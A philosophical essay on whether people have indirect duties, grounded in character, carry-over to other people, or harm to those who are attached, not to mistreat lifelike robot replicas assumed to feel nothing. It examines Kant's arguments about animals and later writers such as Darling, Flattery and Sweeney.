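# Duties about humanlike replicas that are not owed to them: effects on character and harm to people who are attached

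## Replicas without experience, and duties that are about a thing but not owed to it

In moral philosophy, an indirect duty is a duty to treat a thing a certain way only because of what people owe to themselves or to other people. The best-known source is Immanuel Kant, who held that people owe nothing to animals but still condemned cruelty to them. Since the 2000s, writers on the ethics of technology have applied the idea to robots that look and act like living creatures. Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, names close to twenty authors or teams who defend some version of it. The case for indirect duties is strongest for replicas, meaning machines or programs that convincingly reproduce a human being's appearance, speech or behaviour.

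Suppose a woman named Anna dies and her widower buys a household robot with her face and voice. It hums while it cooks, as she did, and asks people about their day in her words. The widower owns it outright. Anna's son, who lives in the house, has come to love it. When someone hits the robot, it flinches and cries out as Anna would have, but it feels nothing.

Companies are working on both parts of this example: the body, and the voice and habits. In the summer of 2026, the Chinese robot maker UBTech launched the U1, which it describes as the first full-sized, ultra-realistic humanoid for mass production (Deccan Chronicle, *Chinese Company Rolls Out Hyper-Realistic Humanoid Robots for Companionship*, 2026). The robot has silicone skin and is meant for private homes (Chang, *UBTech launches lifelike humanoid robots built for companionship in China*, 2026). UBTech could eventually configure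 it to look like a lost loved one (Ulanoff, *UBTech just introduced its first full-size Ultra-Bionic humanoid robot*, 2026). Start-ups simulate the voices and habits of dead people using their emails, photographs and voice recordings (CBS News, *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones*).

### What the example assumes

The example stipulates that the Anna robot behaves convincingly and has no experiences. The stipulation about experience is an assumption for the sake of argument, not a finding about any existing machine. It implies that the robot lacks sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. In DeGrazia and Millum's chapter *Moral Status*, from their book *A Theory of Bioethics*, even a creature that can feel only pain counts as sentient. The assumption is slightly stronger than a denial of sentience, because it also rules out experiences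 that feel neither good nor bad. One can imagine, for example, a being that sees colours although nothing ever feels good or bad to it.

Some philosophers would say that the example describes something impossible. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess AI systems for consciousness, allows for the view that a system's behavioural profile settles whether it is conscious. On that view, if the robot's behaviour matched Anna's closely enough, it would have experiences, so the example could not assume that it has none. The paper also gives a reason to look beyond behaviour when assessing present language models. Their talk of pain is weaker evidence of pain than a dog's yelp, because they were trained to reproduce what human beings say, whereas the dog did not learn to yelp by imitating dogs in pain. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) makes much the same point about first-person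 reports, which could be explained by role-playing a conscious human being.

Whether a machine could have experiences depends on which theory of consciousness is right. Computational functionalists think the right computations are sufficient, so a robot could have experiences. Biological naturalists tie consciousness to features of living organisms, so on their view no current AI system has experiences, as is assumed of the Anna robot. Expert opinion has so far leaned against machine consciousness. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2020 survey in which 3.39% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that current AI systems are conscious, and 82.42% rejected it or leaned against it. It also cites a later survey in which AI researchers gave a median probability of 1% that systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, rising to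 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) tries to combine evidence from many theories into one probabilistic assessment, which came out against consciousness in the language models of 2024.

Those results all concern systems that are at least two years old, and a one in four chance by 2034 is not small. Anyone who applies a conclusion about the Anna robot to a machine in a shop therefore has to argue separately that the machine feels nothing. Assuming that the Anna robot feels nothing is useful because it isolates the reasons that don't depend on the robot's suffering. If that assumption were false, the robot would have a complaint of its own, and any reasons that concern the widower and the son would still hold.

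The assumption is also about the robot, not about what the family believes. The son may know that the robot is a machine and still find that hard to keep in mind over dinner.

### Duties to and duties regarding

A being has moral standing if it counts morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Many philosophers say "moral status" instead, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* treats the two terms as equivalent. According to DeGrazia and Millum, a being has moral standing if and only if moral agents have obligations regarding how they treat it, and they have those obligations for its sake. The Anna robot is puzzling because it may well meet the first condition but not the second.

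*Moral Status* argues that we cannot act for the sake of a being that lacks sentience, because it has no interests for us to take into account. A being has interests only if things can go better or worse from its own point of view, and only a being that can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences has a point of view in this sense. One objection is that a robot cooking dinner has something like a goal, which someone frustrates by unplugging it, so it might seem to have an interest in carrying on. DeGrazia and Millum reply that wanting something partly consists in being disposed to feel satisfaction when one gets it and frustration when one does not, so a robot that cannot feel these things does not want anything. Anyone who thinks that having goals without feelings is enough for having interests will find it less obvious that the robot has none.

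Flattery calls any account on which a being's moral standing depends on what it is like in itself a "properties view", and reports that this is the most common kind. Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel reject it. They argue that philosophers cannot agree which inner properties matter or what words like "consciousness" mean, and that nobody can be certain which beings have the properties. They think standing depends on how a being and those around it relate and respond to one another, so for them the robot's lack of experience would not settle whether it has moral standing.

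When a person owes a duty to someone, breaking it wrongs that individual. In *Two concepts of directed obligation*, De Kenessey (2024) describes a person who stamps on someone else's sand castle out of destructive glee. This is wrong, and it also wrongs the builder. De Kenessey argues that talk of owing covers two relations that usually occur together. In the first, the holder of a right gives others a reason to respect it, which doesn't depend on good results and which the holder can usually waive by consenting. In the second, someone is in a position to demand the conduct, resent its absence and decide whether to forgive. To work out to whom a person owes a duty, one can look for the individual who could release the person from it or fittingly resent its breach.

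A duty can be about a painting but owed to its owner. A woman goes abroad for a year and leaves a watercolour with a friend, who promises to keep it out of the sun. The friend hangs it in a south-facing window and the colours fade. The promise concerns only how the painting is treated, but the friend owes it to the woman. She could have released the friend from it by telephoning to say that she no longer cared about the picture, and she is the one who can resent the damage. *Moral Status* likewise holds that if wantonly destroying a painting is wrong, it wrongs the people who have legitimate claims over the painting.

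The friend has a duty regarding the painting, which is a duty about how to treat it that is owed to someone else. The distinction between duties regarding a thing and duties to it comes from Kant's discussion of animals. In Svoboda's reconstruction in *Duties Regarding Nature*, a person has a duty regarding an entity if and only if a direct duty requires that person to act in ways that happen to affect the entity. Kant thought that people who believe they have duties to animals have mistaken duties regarding animals for duties to them.

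Animals also show the difference between a duty regarding a thing and an indirect duty. In *The Case for Animal Rights*, Regan imagines a neighbour who kicks your dog. On what Regan calls indirect duty views, the neighbour wrongs you, because it is wrong to upset people, but does not wrong the dog. Most people would say that the neighbour wrongs you both. If so, the neighbour has a duty to the dog and also owes you a duty regarding the dog. The duty regarding the dog is indirect only if the dog has no claim and the whole case against kicking it rests on what the neighbour owes to human beings. Nobody doubts that the painting meets this condition. The Anna robot also meets it if, as assumed, the robot feels nothing, and if standing requires experience.

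An indirect duty can still be demanding. A museum, for example, may owe the public years of costly care for a fresco. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against inferring a being's status from the strength of the reasons for treating it well. It may be worse, for instance, for a parent to kill their own child than to kill a stranger's, though the two children have the same status. So even a very strong duty not to harm the Anna robot would not show that the robot has standing.

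### Four reasons not to beat the robot

One evening the widower, angry about something else, beats the robot with a poker while it begs him in Anna's voice to stop. Many people would think this wrong. If he has a duty to stop, he might owe it to any of four parties.

If the robot has no experiences, as we are assuming, then he cannot owe the duty to the robot, at least for anyone who holds that a being without experiences cannot have moral standing. If the robot were in pain, it would be natural to say that he owed it to the robot.

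He might owe the duty to himself. The beating may make him a worse man, or it may show a cruelty already in him. In a passage that Svoboda quotes, Kant describes violent treatment of animals as a breach of a human being's duty to himself.

He might owe it to people he will deal with later not to beat the robot. If beating it wears down his reluctance to hurt anything that cries out, his son or a future partner may suffer. This is a claim about cause and effect, called carry-over from here on, so evidence could count directly against it, as it could not against a claim about what he owes himself.

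Or he might owe it to people who are attached to the robot or to the woman it depicts. The son is attached to the robot and can hear the blows through the wall. Anna's sister may detest the robot and still find it unbearable that someone is beating a thing with Anna's face. Such feelings can count even if the robot doesn't matter in itself. *Moral Status* similarly says that the interests of a person who holds a shrine or idol sacred can give other people a reason to treat it with care, without giving the object independent standing.

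These reasons usually apply together, which makes it easy to credit one with the force of another, but they can apply separately. Suppose the widower beats the robot on the last night of his life, while the son is abroad, and nobody ever finds out. There are no later victims and no grief, so if he still does wrong, it must be because of what he owes himself. Now suppose instead that he has grown tired of the robot and calmly sells it for scrap while the son pleads with him. He may show no cruelty towards the robot, and the sale need not make him readier to hit anyone, but it still hurts the son badly.

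DeGrazia and Millum use secrecy in a similar way to argue about animals. In their example, someone beats a wild bird to death and no one else will find out. The bird has no owner and the act offends nobody, yet it is clearly wrong, and they conclude that only the bird's own moral standing can explain why. The Anna robot's standing can't provide the same explanation. If secretly beating the robot is wrong, the fault must lie in the man or in what he will go on to do, and someone who finds neither explanation convincing should consider whether the beating is wrong at all.

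The question about the Anna robot then has two parts. The first is whether duties to oneself, to possible later victims and to people attached to the robot would protect it reliably, even in secret, against its owner, and when nobody loves it any more. The second is whether such protection, if reliable, would amount to some form of moral standing. Critics of indirect duties to animals have raised both points. *A Reconsideration of Indirect Duties Regarding Non-Human Organisms* (2014) lists, among the damaging objections to the usual reading of Kant, that it supports only weak obligations and that it misidentifies people's reasons for treating other creatures well. The objection about weak obligations applies to both dogs and replicas, but the objection about reasons has less force for replicas, because they are assumed to have no suffering that the theory could overlook.

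Carry-over does not give a replica moral standing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that having to treat a being as if it had moral status, in order to avoid bad consequences for others, does not mean that it has that status, since the reasons are for the sake of the others. The entry is less definite about two other kinds of argument. Some virtue ethicists hold that harming animals is incompatible with displaying good character, and some contractualists (who derive morality from terms that people could reasonably agree to) hold that a person may refuse any agreement that leaves those they care about without sufficient status. The son could make a similar argument about the robot. Philosophers disagree about whether such arguments give reasons for the sake of the being itself, and it is hard to see what "its sake" could refer to for a robot that feels nothing.

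## Kant's argument about animals, and whether it reaches a manufactured thing

Kant argued against cruelty to animals in two places. The earlier argument, which survives in students' notes on his lectures, mainly concerns how someone who is cruel to animals will treat other people. The later one, in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), treats such cruelty as a breach of a duty to oneself. The two arguments face different problems when applied to robots.

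### The old dog

In the *Lectures on Ethics*, Kant considers a man who shoots his dog because it is too old to be useful. The man violates no duty to the dog, since the dog "cannot judge". But he damages his own humanity, which he has a duty to show towards mankind, because people who are cruel to animals become hard towards human beings as well. Kant illustrates this with a series of engravings by William Hogarth from 1751, in which a child who pinches the tail of a dog or cat grows into a man who runs over a child with his cart, and then into a murderer. Kant adds that in England butchers and doctors do not sit on juries, because being used to the sight of death has hardened them.

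Kant connects the dog with people by their likeness, calling animals an "analogue of humanity". A dog that has served its master faithfully for years has acted like a loyal human servant, who would deserve a reward. So the master should keep the dog until it dies, and in doing so he practises the gratitude he owes to human beings. Kant says this holds wherever the acts of animals are analogous to human acts and "spring from the same principles".

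Kant makes three claims in these remarks about the man who shot the dog. The formative claim is that cruel acts make the man's character worse. The carry-over claim is that his cruelty to animals spreads to how he treats people. The expressive claim is that we can judge a man's heart by how he treats animals, because the act shows a vice he already has. This last claim could be true even if shooting the dog did not harden him and he never hurt anyone else.

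It is unwise to rely on the exact wording of the lecture notes, because Kant never authorised them and was sceptical about student notes in general (Camenzind 2021, *Kantian Ethics and the Animal Turn*). Sargentis, in *Kant on our duties regarding animals*, traces them to lectures that Kant probably gave around 1775.

### A duty to oneself

In the lectures, Kant concluded that duties regarding animals are indirect duties towards mankind. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he instead says that gratitude for the long service of an old horse or dog is, considered directly, only ever a duty of the human being to himself. Guyer (1991), in *Kant on Duties Regarding Nature*, describes this as a reversal in which a duty to preserve and cultivate one's own moral character replaces duties to other people.

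Kant now objects to cruelty because it dulls a person's shared feeling of the animals' suffering, and so weakens and gradually uproots a natural predisposition that is very useful to morality in dealings with other people. He still lets people kill animals painlessly and work them within their strength, but he condemns agonising experiments done for mere speculation when the same end could be reached without them.

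Kant places these duties among the perfect duties to oneself. A perfect duty requires or forbids a kind of action, whereas an imperfect duty requires a person to adopt a general policy, such as developing their talents. Camenzind takes this classification to mean that torturing an animal is forbidden even if nobody else owns it and no third party is harmed. If the same held for the Anna robot, the widower could not defend himself by saying that he had paid for it or that his son was out.

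### Why a dog cannot bind its master

Kant denies that we have duties to animals because of his view of what can put someone under an obligation. He writes that a duty to someone is moral constraint by that individual's will. Baranzke (2004), in *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant*, finds two conditions in the passage. Whoever binds me must be a person, meaning a being that can itself be under obligations, and I must be able to encounter that person in experience. Animals, plants and stones fail the first condition, and God and angels fail the second.

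Müller (2022), in *Korsgaard's Duties towards Animals*, explains that on Kant's view only a person can bind anyone, because a claim appeals to a law whose authority both sides accept. He borrows an example from the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard, in which a foreigner tells a Frenchwoman that French law requires her to do something for him. This gives her a reason only if they both accept some further law, for instance that everyone should obey the laws of their own country. For Kant, rational beings share the moral law because each of them legislates it. A dog takes no part in making that law, so it cannot appeal to the law to bind anyone.

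People nevertheless feel that they owe things to their dogs, a mistake Kant calls an "amphiboly". He had used the term in the *Critique of Pure Reason* for confusing an object of pure understanding with an appearance. In the moral case, according to Camenzind, people confuse the object of a duty with its source, the being who has the authority to impose it. When someone sits up all night with a sick dog, the dog is the object of their care, and it is natural to suppose that the dog also imposes the duty.

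According to Sargentis, we make this mistake because animals resemble us. We tend to see what they do as falling under the same moral principles as our own acts, and so we come to think that we owe them something. If that is right, a replica should mislead people more than a dog does. The Anna robot produces a plea for mercy in words, which a dog cannot do. The plea has the form of a claim, but on Kant's view nobody has made one if there is no will behind the words.

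The robot's lack of experience plays no part in this. Benossi and Bernecker (2022), in *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics*, argue that robots could not possibly meet Kant's standards for moral agency. If so, even a robot in agony would, like the dog, have no claim on anyone. The lack of experience matters instead when we ask whether the widower has even an indirect duty to leave the robot alone.

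### The cheque

In *When the Tail Wags the Dog*, Timmermann (2005) writes that indirect duties are duties "only in a manner of speaking". Suppose you owe someone money and the only way to repay it is to write a cheque. You then have an indirect duty to write one. If you also have cash, you may use either. Settling the debt is morally good, but writing a cheque is good only as a way of settling it. Similarly, on Kant's account, treating animals decently is a means of looking after one's own moral condition and has no moral worth as decent treatment of animals.

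Kantians disagree about whether indirect duties are genuine duties. Timmermann reports that Onora O'Neill regards them as real duties that bind everyone who can have duties, and that Lara Denis calls duties regarding animals genuine. A person who can pay only by cheque must write one, so O'Neill and Denis seem right that the requirement can be strict. But Timmermann's example also shows how easily the requirement can shift to a different act, since a person who can pay in cash need not write a cheque. Similarly, if the robot's cries are what would blunt the widower's sympathy, he could meet his obligation by switching off its voice before he picked up the poker. Allen Wood also objected that if cruelty to animals happened to make people kinder, the argument would apparently imply that people should be cruel to them.

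### Whether "dulls" is still a prediction

Critics have often complained that Kant's case against cruelty rests on doubtful psychology. Camenzind replies, with some justification, that this complaint applies only to the lectures. There, Kant argues that cruelty to animals hardens a person's character, and that this leads the person to mistreat other people. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant needs to claim only that a cruel man damages a capacity he has a duty to maintain, and that this capacity generally helps people behave well. Kant no longer has to predict that this particular man will hurt someone.

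The later version still relies on a causal step from the act to the damage, since "dulls", "weakens" and "gradually uproots" all describe effects. A man might beat his dog once, be appalled, and be gentler with every living thing for the rest of his life. His shared feeling would then be stronger than before, so Kant's reason would give no grounds for condemning the beating. The later version therefore depends on one psychological claim, where the earlier depended on two. That is an improvement, but the argument is less independent of such claims than Camenzind suggests.

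Baranzke accepts that the argument from dulled feeling is empirical, and says it would fail if someone proved that mistreating animals had no effect on how people treat one another. She finds a stronger argument in the way Kant arranged his book. In her view, the ban on cruelty rests on respect for the humanity in one's own person. Kant did not list it among duties to other people or among the imperfect duties of self-improvement, so she concludes that it cannot rest on benefits to others or on becoming a better person. However, the arrangement of the book shows only to whom Kant thought the duty was owed. It doesn't explain why beating a dog should breach that duty, and Kant's explanation in the passage is that it dulls one's feeling.

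Svoboda's *A Reconsideration of Indirect Duties Regarding Non-Human Organisms* instead derives the duty to avoid cruelty to animals from the imperfect duty to perfect oneself morally. Svoboda argues that a mere forecast about future conduct could not create a duty. Kant himself describes a man who is cold by temperament and indifferent to suffering, but who helps people because it is right. Such a man can do everything he owes to others without sympathy, so if the only objection to cruelty were that it reduces sympathy, avoiding it would be sensible advice rather than a duty. On Svoboda's account, people must cultivate virtues such as benevolence and may not do things that erode them. This makes avoiding cruelty an obligation, but the argument still depends on the causal claim that cruelty erodes those virtues.

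Broadie and Pybus raise a more radical objection in *Kant's Treatment of Animals* (1974). They argue that Kant meant duties to follow from rationality as such, whereas if cruelty to animals makes human beings unsympathetic, that is only a contingent fact about them. A Kantian can reply with Timmermann's cheque. The duty to look after one's moral capacities might hold for every rational being, while human psychology determines only how human beings must fulfil it, just as the contents of a debtor's wallet determine how he can pay. This reply seems good to me as far as it goes, but it implies that nobody can work out what the duty requires without knowing the psychology.

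Svoboda quotes Kant as saying that any action by which we torment animals is "demeaning to ourselves", a remark that makes no prediction. A man can demean himself on the last night of his life, when there is no time left for anything to be gradually uprooted. Oddly, the remark comes from the lectures, even though Camenzind thinks their version of the argument is more exposed to doubts about psychology. It is easy to say what is demeaning about tormenting a dog, because the dog suffers. Someone who applied the remark to the Anna robot would have to explain what is demeaning without mentioning any torment.

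### Whether there is anything to share with a replica

The Anna robot's behaviour is a far closer analogue of human behaviour than a dog's is. The robot talks, remembers birthdays and pleads. But Kant also required that the acts of animals spring from the same principles as ours, and the robot meets this condition less well than a dog does. Sargentis points to a note in the *Critique of Judgment* in which Kant infers from the similar behaviour of animals and human beings that animals also act on representations, and are not the machines Descartes claimed they were. Sargentis traces the likeness to an animal nature that we share with them, with drives to preserve ourselves, to reproduce and to live with others. The Anna robot has no such nature. It is roughly the kind of machine Descartes took a dog to be, and Kant's argument about dogs depends on their not being machines of that kind.

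The difference between animals and robots matters most for shared feeling. Kant held that animals have sensations, so a man who winces when a dog yelps shares the dog's pain. The robot feels no pain when it cries out, so on a strict reading of Kant's words, the widower has no shared feeling of its suffering to dull.

On a looser reading, cruelty damages a disposition to respond to signs of suffering. The widower would respond to Anna's voice before he could reflect on its source, and he would have to suppress that response to go on hitting the robot. The modern argument about robots needs this reading, and Kant's remark about juries gives it some support. Doctors see death while helping people, not through cruelty, yet he thought that getting used to the sight had hardened them. If the sight alone can do that, a convincing imitation might too. But then a technician who tests the robot's cries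 all day would also be at risk, and so might an actor who plays a torturer.

There is also reason to doubt that the widower's sympathy would weaken, because he knows the robot feels nothing. Ignoring its cries might teach him to tell real suffering from a recording rather than make him indifferent to suffering. We cannot tell from Kant's text which would happen.

Gratitude may extend to the robot more easily. Kant's old dog deserves its keep because its service resembles that of a faithful servant, and the robot has cooked and kept the widower company for years. Selling it for scrap could look ungrateful without causing it any pain. Timmermann, who thinks animal pain matters directly, still allows that reasoning by analogy might explain why killing a faithful old dog is ungrateful as opposed to cruel. But a washing machine also gives long service. Neither machine is loyal, so anyone who thinks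 the robot calls for gratitude and the washing machine does not must rely on the robot's appearance of loyalty.

### Crystals, plants and artefacts

Kant had another argument that does not depend on suffering. Just before he discusses animals in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, he condemns a propensity to destroy beautiful things in lifeless nature, and mentions crystals and plants. He says this destructiveness weakens a person's disposition to love something without intending to use it, a feeling that is not itself moral but prepares the way for morality. Baranzke concludes that only our duty to ourselves restrains us from wantonly destroying things that have no sensation. The Anna robot would then belong with the crystal and get less protection than the dog, because Kant thought cruelty to animals "far more intimately opposed" to a person's duty to himself.

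A robot is manufactured, but Timmermann observes that Kant's examples of lifeless things we could have a duty not to destroy are all products of nature. He wonders whether Kant thought that destroying artefacts does no psychological harm, or whether crystals and plants were just his favourite examples of beauty. Another possibility is that Kant left artefacts out because their makers also deserve consideration, which would complicate the case.

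Guyer's account of natural beauty suggests a further explanation. In the *Critique of Judgment*, Kant says that reason takes an interest in any sign that nature suits our purposes. A beautiful crystal is such a sign because we cannot think of it as made to please us, as we can a work of art. A companion robot's face is not such a sign, since a company designed it to please. But Guyer doubts that this interest amounts to a duty. He thinks the duty depends instead on Kant's idea that beauty can symbolise moral freedom and so help to form a moral disposition.

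The reason Kant gives in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, which concerns loving something without wanting to use it, is broader than his examples. People can love a painting this way, and Anna's son may love the robot this way too, so the argument could probably extend to artefacts. But it would not explain what seems wrong with the beating. It would give the same kind of reason not to beat the robot as not to smash a fine vase, whether or not the robot pleaded in Anna's voice, and it might give no reason at all to spare a plain-looking replica.

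Kant gives an even more practical reason in the lectures. He says we should not destroy things that can still be used, because someone else may want them. His wording is broad enough to cover a working robot, so being manufactured does not rule out a duty regarding it, just as it did not for the friend's watercolour. But a rule against waste would let the widower torment the robot every evening as long as he did not break it.

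### Using a thing and maltreating it

Broadie and Pybus think that Kant's argument, if it worked, would have the absurd result that we may not use anything as a means, even a spade. As they read him, he argues that using animals as means will lead us to use people as means. But he classes everything that is not a person as a thing, which we may use as a means. Only rationality could set animals apart from other things in a morally relevant way, and he says that they lack it, so he cannot confine the argument to animals.

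Regan replied in 1976 that Broadie and Pybus had misread Kant. As they summarise his criticism in a later article, maltreating an animal is different from using it as a means, and Kant objects only to maltreatment. In *The Case for Animal Rights*, Regan adds that Kant never says it is wrong to use animals as beasts of burden. Kant's text supports Regan, since Kant expressly lets people put animals to work within the limits of the animals' strength.

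Regan's distinction is clear enough for a horse, because overwork and beating hurt it, but it is less clear for a robot. Suppose a company sells a replica for people to beat when they are angry, and the widower buys one. He is using it as its makers intended. If he also maltreats it, that would have to be because his treatment would be cruel if it were a human being, since he can't make things go badly for the replica.

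That definition at least excludes the spade, because digging does not resemble any human cruelty. It also suggests an answer to Broadie and Pybus, who dismiss the likeness between animals and people as unhelpful because animals cannot act on principles. A likeness can affect the person who sees it without giving the thing any moral importance. It may be enough that beating something with a human face changes a person in a way that digging does not. This answer is only as strong as the psychological evidence that such a change occurs.

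### Kantian duties to animals themselves

Several Kantians have tried to show that we owe duties to animals after all. Müller lists Wood and Timmermann among them, and considers Korsgaard's account the most developed. On her account, when I decide to go out for coffee, I treat that goal as giving other people reasons too, such as a reason not to block my way needlessly. Korsgaard argues that I give my ends this importance because achieving them is good for me, and that I would be inconsistent to deny the same importance to other creatures for whom things can be good or bad. Since things can be good or bad for animals, she concludes that they have claims on us.

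Müller objects that these are still duties regarding animals in Kant's sense. Korsgaard agrees that animals take no part in making the moral law, and holds only that the law protects them. Even if her argument succeeds, it does not extend to the Anna robot, because nothing is good or bad for a thing that has no experiences. Someone could reply that the robot has a good of its own because it recharges itself and shields its face, but Timmermann mocks a similar idea about self-preservation by pointing out that a rubber ball always returns to its shape after a kick.

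According to Timmermann, Korsgaard still regards Kant's original argument as a plausible source of duties regarding beings without sentience, such as plants. A Kantian who agrees with her about dogs could therefore still apply that argument to replicas, but would have to show that mistreating replicas damages people.

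## The argument that cruelty to replicas spreads to people, premise by premise

Most writers who apply Kant to robots borrow only the carry-over claim from his lectures. They can do without his view that only a rational will puts people under obligations, and without his duties to oneself. They need a prediction about how people who mistreat lifelike machines will go on to treat one another, and a moral premise that turns the prediction into a duty. Flattery sets out the argument in three steps, which come to this:

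1. People who regularly treat sentient-seeming robots badly become likelier to treat human beings badly.
2. People ought to avoid whatever makes them likelier to treat human beings badly.
3. So people ought to avoid treating sentient-seeming robots badly.

A sentient-seeming robot is one that looks and behaves like a being that can feel. This includes the Anna robot but not a factory welding arm. "People" means most people, since habits vary. Treating a robot badly means treating it in a way that would be wrong if it had moral standing.

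That last definition is very broad. The widower has the robot cook every evening, pays it nothing and can sell it whenever he likes. This would be slavery if the robot had the standing of a human being, but it is hard to believe that the arrangement makes him more likely to enslave someone. The first premise is plausible only for a narrower range of acts, such as beating the robot or taunting it while it pleads.

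The first premise also contains the word "regularly", which is missing from the conclusion. The premises show only that people should avoid making a habit of mistreating robots, so they don't rule out a single beating. Someone could reply that each beating does a little of the damage, as each cigarette does. But then each beating is only slightly wrong, which doesn't fit the strong reaction many people have to the thought of the widower using the poker even once.

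Flattery assumes the second premise without arguing for it, and treats it as a prima facie duty, one that holds unless a weightier reason overrides it. Without that qualification, the premise would rule out a third drink or a job as stressful as policing, examples Flattery raises as a worry about turning the argument into law. Because the duty can be overridden, its strength depends on how much the risk increases, weighed against what people would have to give up. Leaving a robot alone usually means giving up only the satisfaction of hitting it, so even a small increase in risk might be enough to support the duty.

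### Darling, Levy and Anderson

Flattery was refining an argument that others had already made. The best-known version comes from Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, who extended Kant's argument about cruelty to animals to robotic companions. In 2016 she proposed some legal protection for social robots. Selinger, in *How we treat animals will inform our future with robots*, credits her with showing how easily people become attached to robots with even basic lifelike features.

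David Levy, who has written widely on relationships with robots, worried more about children. In a 2009 passage quoted by Sweeney (2022) in *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights*, Levy imagines parents who scream at a robot or hit it. Although the robot feels nothing, their children might come to think this is an acceptable way to treat people.

Darling expects the person who hits the robot to get worse. On Levy's account, the widower might not change, while his son learns from watching him. The first premise then has to cover effects on onlookers, and the second has to forbid leading other people to behave badly as well as becoming worse oneself. That is reasonable, but the widower is less directly responsible for a blow that his son chooses to strike ten years later. Levy's argument also doesn't apply to a beating that nobody sees.

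In *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, Anderson starts from Isaac Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man", in which a robot called Andrew must obey human beings and may not injure them. When bullies order him to take himself apart, he can neither refuse nor fight back. Anderson thinks a robot like Andrew would probably have moral standing. But she argues that these rules would be unacceptable even if he had none, because letting people harm something so humanlike makes them more likely to harm each other.

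Anderson also claims that Kant's argument becomes stronger the more a machine looks or functions like a human being, and that the argument does not require people to treat the machine as if it had human standing. Kant distinguished using an animal from mistreating it, and she applies this distinction to machines without standing. This permits the widower's dinners, and so avoids the problem with Flattery's broad definition.

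She is stricter about risk and holds that ethical rules must require respectful treatment of things without standing if there is "any chance" that people would otherwise treat each other worse. Taken literally, that would also forbid the third drink. Flattery's weaker duty is easier to defend, but defending it still requires evidence that the risk is more than merely possible.

### How a blow to a machine could affect a person

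The first premise needs a mechanism, and Flattery describes one in three steps. A robot's lifelike behaviour triggers the moral reactions people have to each other, such as sympathy or a reluctance to strike. Someone who mistreats the robot has to suppress those reactions, and doing so regularly weakens them. The same reactions guide how people treat human beings, so the person comes to treat human beings worse.

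Suppose the widower raises the poker, the robot begs in Anna's voice, and he hesitates before he makes himself swing. After fifty such evenings, he no longer hesitates. Then his son provokes him, and he hits the boy without thinking.

According to Flattery, such quick reactions matter so much because people have no time to deliberate about every encounter. If so, weakened reactions would do most of their damage where people act before they think. The Hogarth engravings that Kant cited lead up to a murder, but someone who plans a murder has time to remember that the victim is not a robot. A slap is a more likely result than a planned killing, and a failure to notice that someone is upset is more likely still.

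Each of the three links could fail even if the others held. The widower might feel nothing for the robot, and so have no reaction to suppress. Or he might suppress the reaction every night without weakening it, as a dieter can refuse cake every day and still want it as much. Or the reaction might weaken only towards robots, just as a nurse who has learned to give injections without wincing may still wince when her own child falls over. The argument needs all three links, and evidence that people feel sorry for robots supports only the first.

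### Robots do not suffer

The most obvious difference between a dog and a robot is that the dog can be hurt. Levy himself concluded from this that the comparison with animals is a poor basis for robot rights, so he relied instead on the example that our treatment of robots sets for children. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio (2018), in *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, go further, arguing that comparisons with animals mislead us about the moral standing of humanoid robots, legal liability for them, and how mistreating them affects the way people treat each other.

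Flattery replies that Kant never gave the dog's pain as the reason for sparing it. Someone who habitually kicks stray dogs becomes callous because he perceives their pain and carries on, and he could perceive much the same thing in a robot. This seems right, because carry-over is a claim about causes and needs only an appearance of pain that can make people callous. It therefore avoids the difficulty about shared feeling that a strict reading of *The Metaphysics of Morals* raises for robots.

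In his blog post *Are robots like animals?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019), the philosopher John Danaher agrees with Johnson and Verdicchio that the comparison with animals adds little here. He thinks only evidence about robots can show whether cruelty to robots carries over to people. If he is right, pointing out differences between dogs and robots no longer refutes the argument, but the overlap between animal abuse and child abuse, which Darling had appealed to, also gives it weaker support.

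The difference in suffering still matters if the prediction turns out to be false. Even if beating dogs had no effect on how people treat each other, the dogs' suffering would be an excellent reason not to beat them. If beating replicas had no such effect, this argument would provide no reason against it. Johnson and Verdicchio also point out that, even if the prediction is true, people could deal with the risk by making robots less humanlike, whereas nobody can redesign animals so that they don't suffer.

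### We know that they do not suffer

Sweeney moves the objection from what robots feel to what people believe. We think pain causes a dog's yelp, but we explicitly believe that pain does not cause a social robot's. If so, hitting robots might be a habit of hitting things we believe cannot feel, and that habit need not affect how we treat things that can.

Sweeney supports this with a theory she calls fictional dualism. On this view, a social robot is a mechanical object with a fictional character laid over it. Designers supply its movements, look and sounds, and the people who live with it imagine the rest. Someone who pities a robot vacuum cleaner stuck under the sofa is pitying a character whose wishes are frustrated. The feeling may be just like the one they had when their gerbil got stuck in its tube, but Sweeney thinks it has a different significance. She compares it to crying at a film.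 People really cry, but a few minutes later they laugh about it outside the cinema because they know nobody was hurt. Watching someone damage a robot can likewise be distressing, but she doubts that the distress lasts.

Flattery answers that moral reactions are not very sensitive to beliefs about sentience. He cites experiments and well-known incidents in which people balked at harming robots, or were upset to see others do it, even though they knew the robots were machines. But Sweeney grants that people react this way. She and Flattery disagree about whether overriding a reaction to something one knows to be a machine later weakens the same reaction to people. Flattery's evidence is about people's reactions at the time, so it cannot settle this. Flattery is also right that the central claims of fictional dualism are empirical. Sweeney's remark that distress at a damaged robot fades quickly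 is a prediction too.

The comparison with films looks weakest in the widower's case. A cinema audience watches someone else do the harm in a film that soon ends, whereas he has to strike the robot himself and then go on living with it. The character he attributes to the robot is also not wholly fictional, because he has built it largely out of memories of his wife.

Another difference is that violent games and sports take place in a restricted setting, such as a virtual world or a match with rules, where people know when fighting is allowed. Sweeney argues that both may do people good on the whole, and suggests that the setting is one reason. She thinks damaging robots might also be a safe way to let off steam, which is easy to imagine for a robot in a gym with a bell at the end of each round. A household robot has no such setting. The widower beats it in the kitchen where he also argues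 with his son, and nothing marks when he should go back to being gentle.

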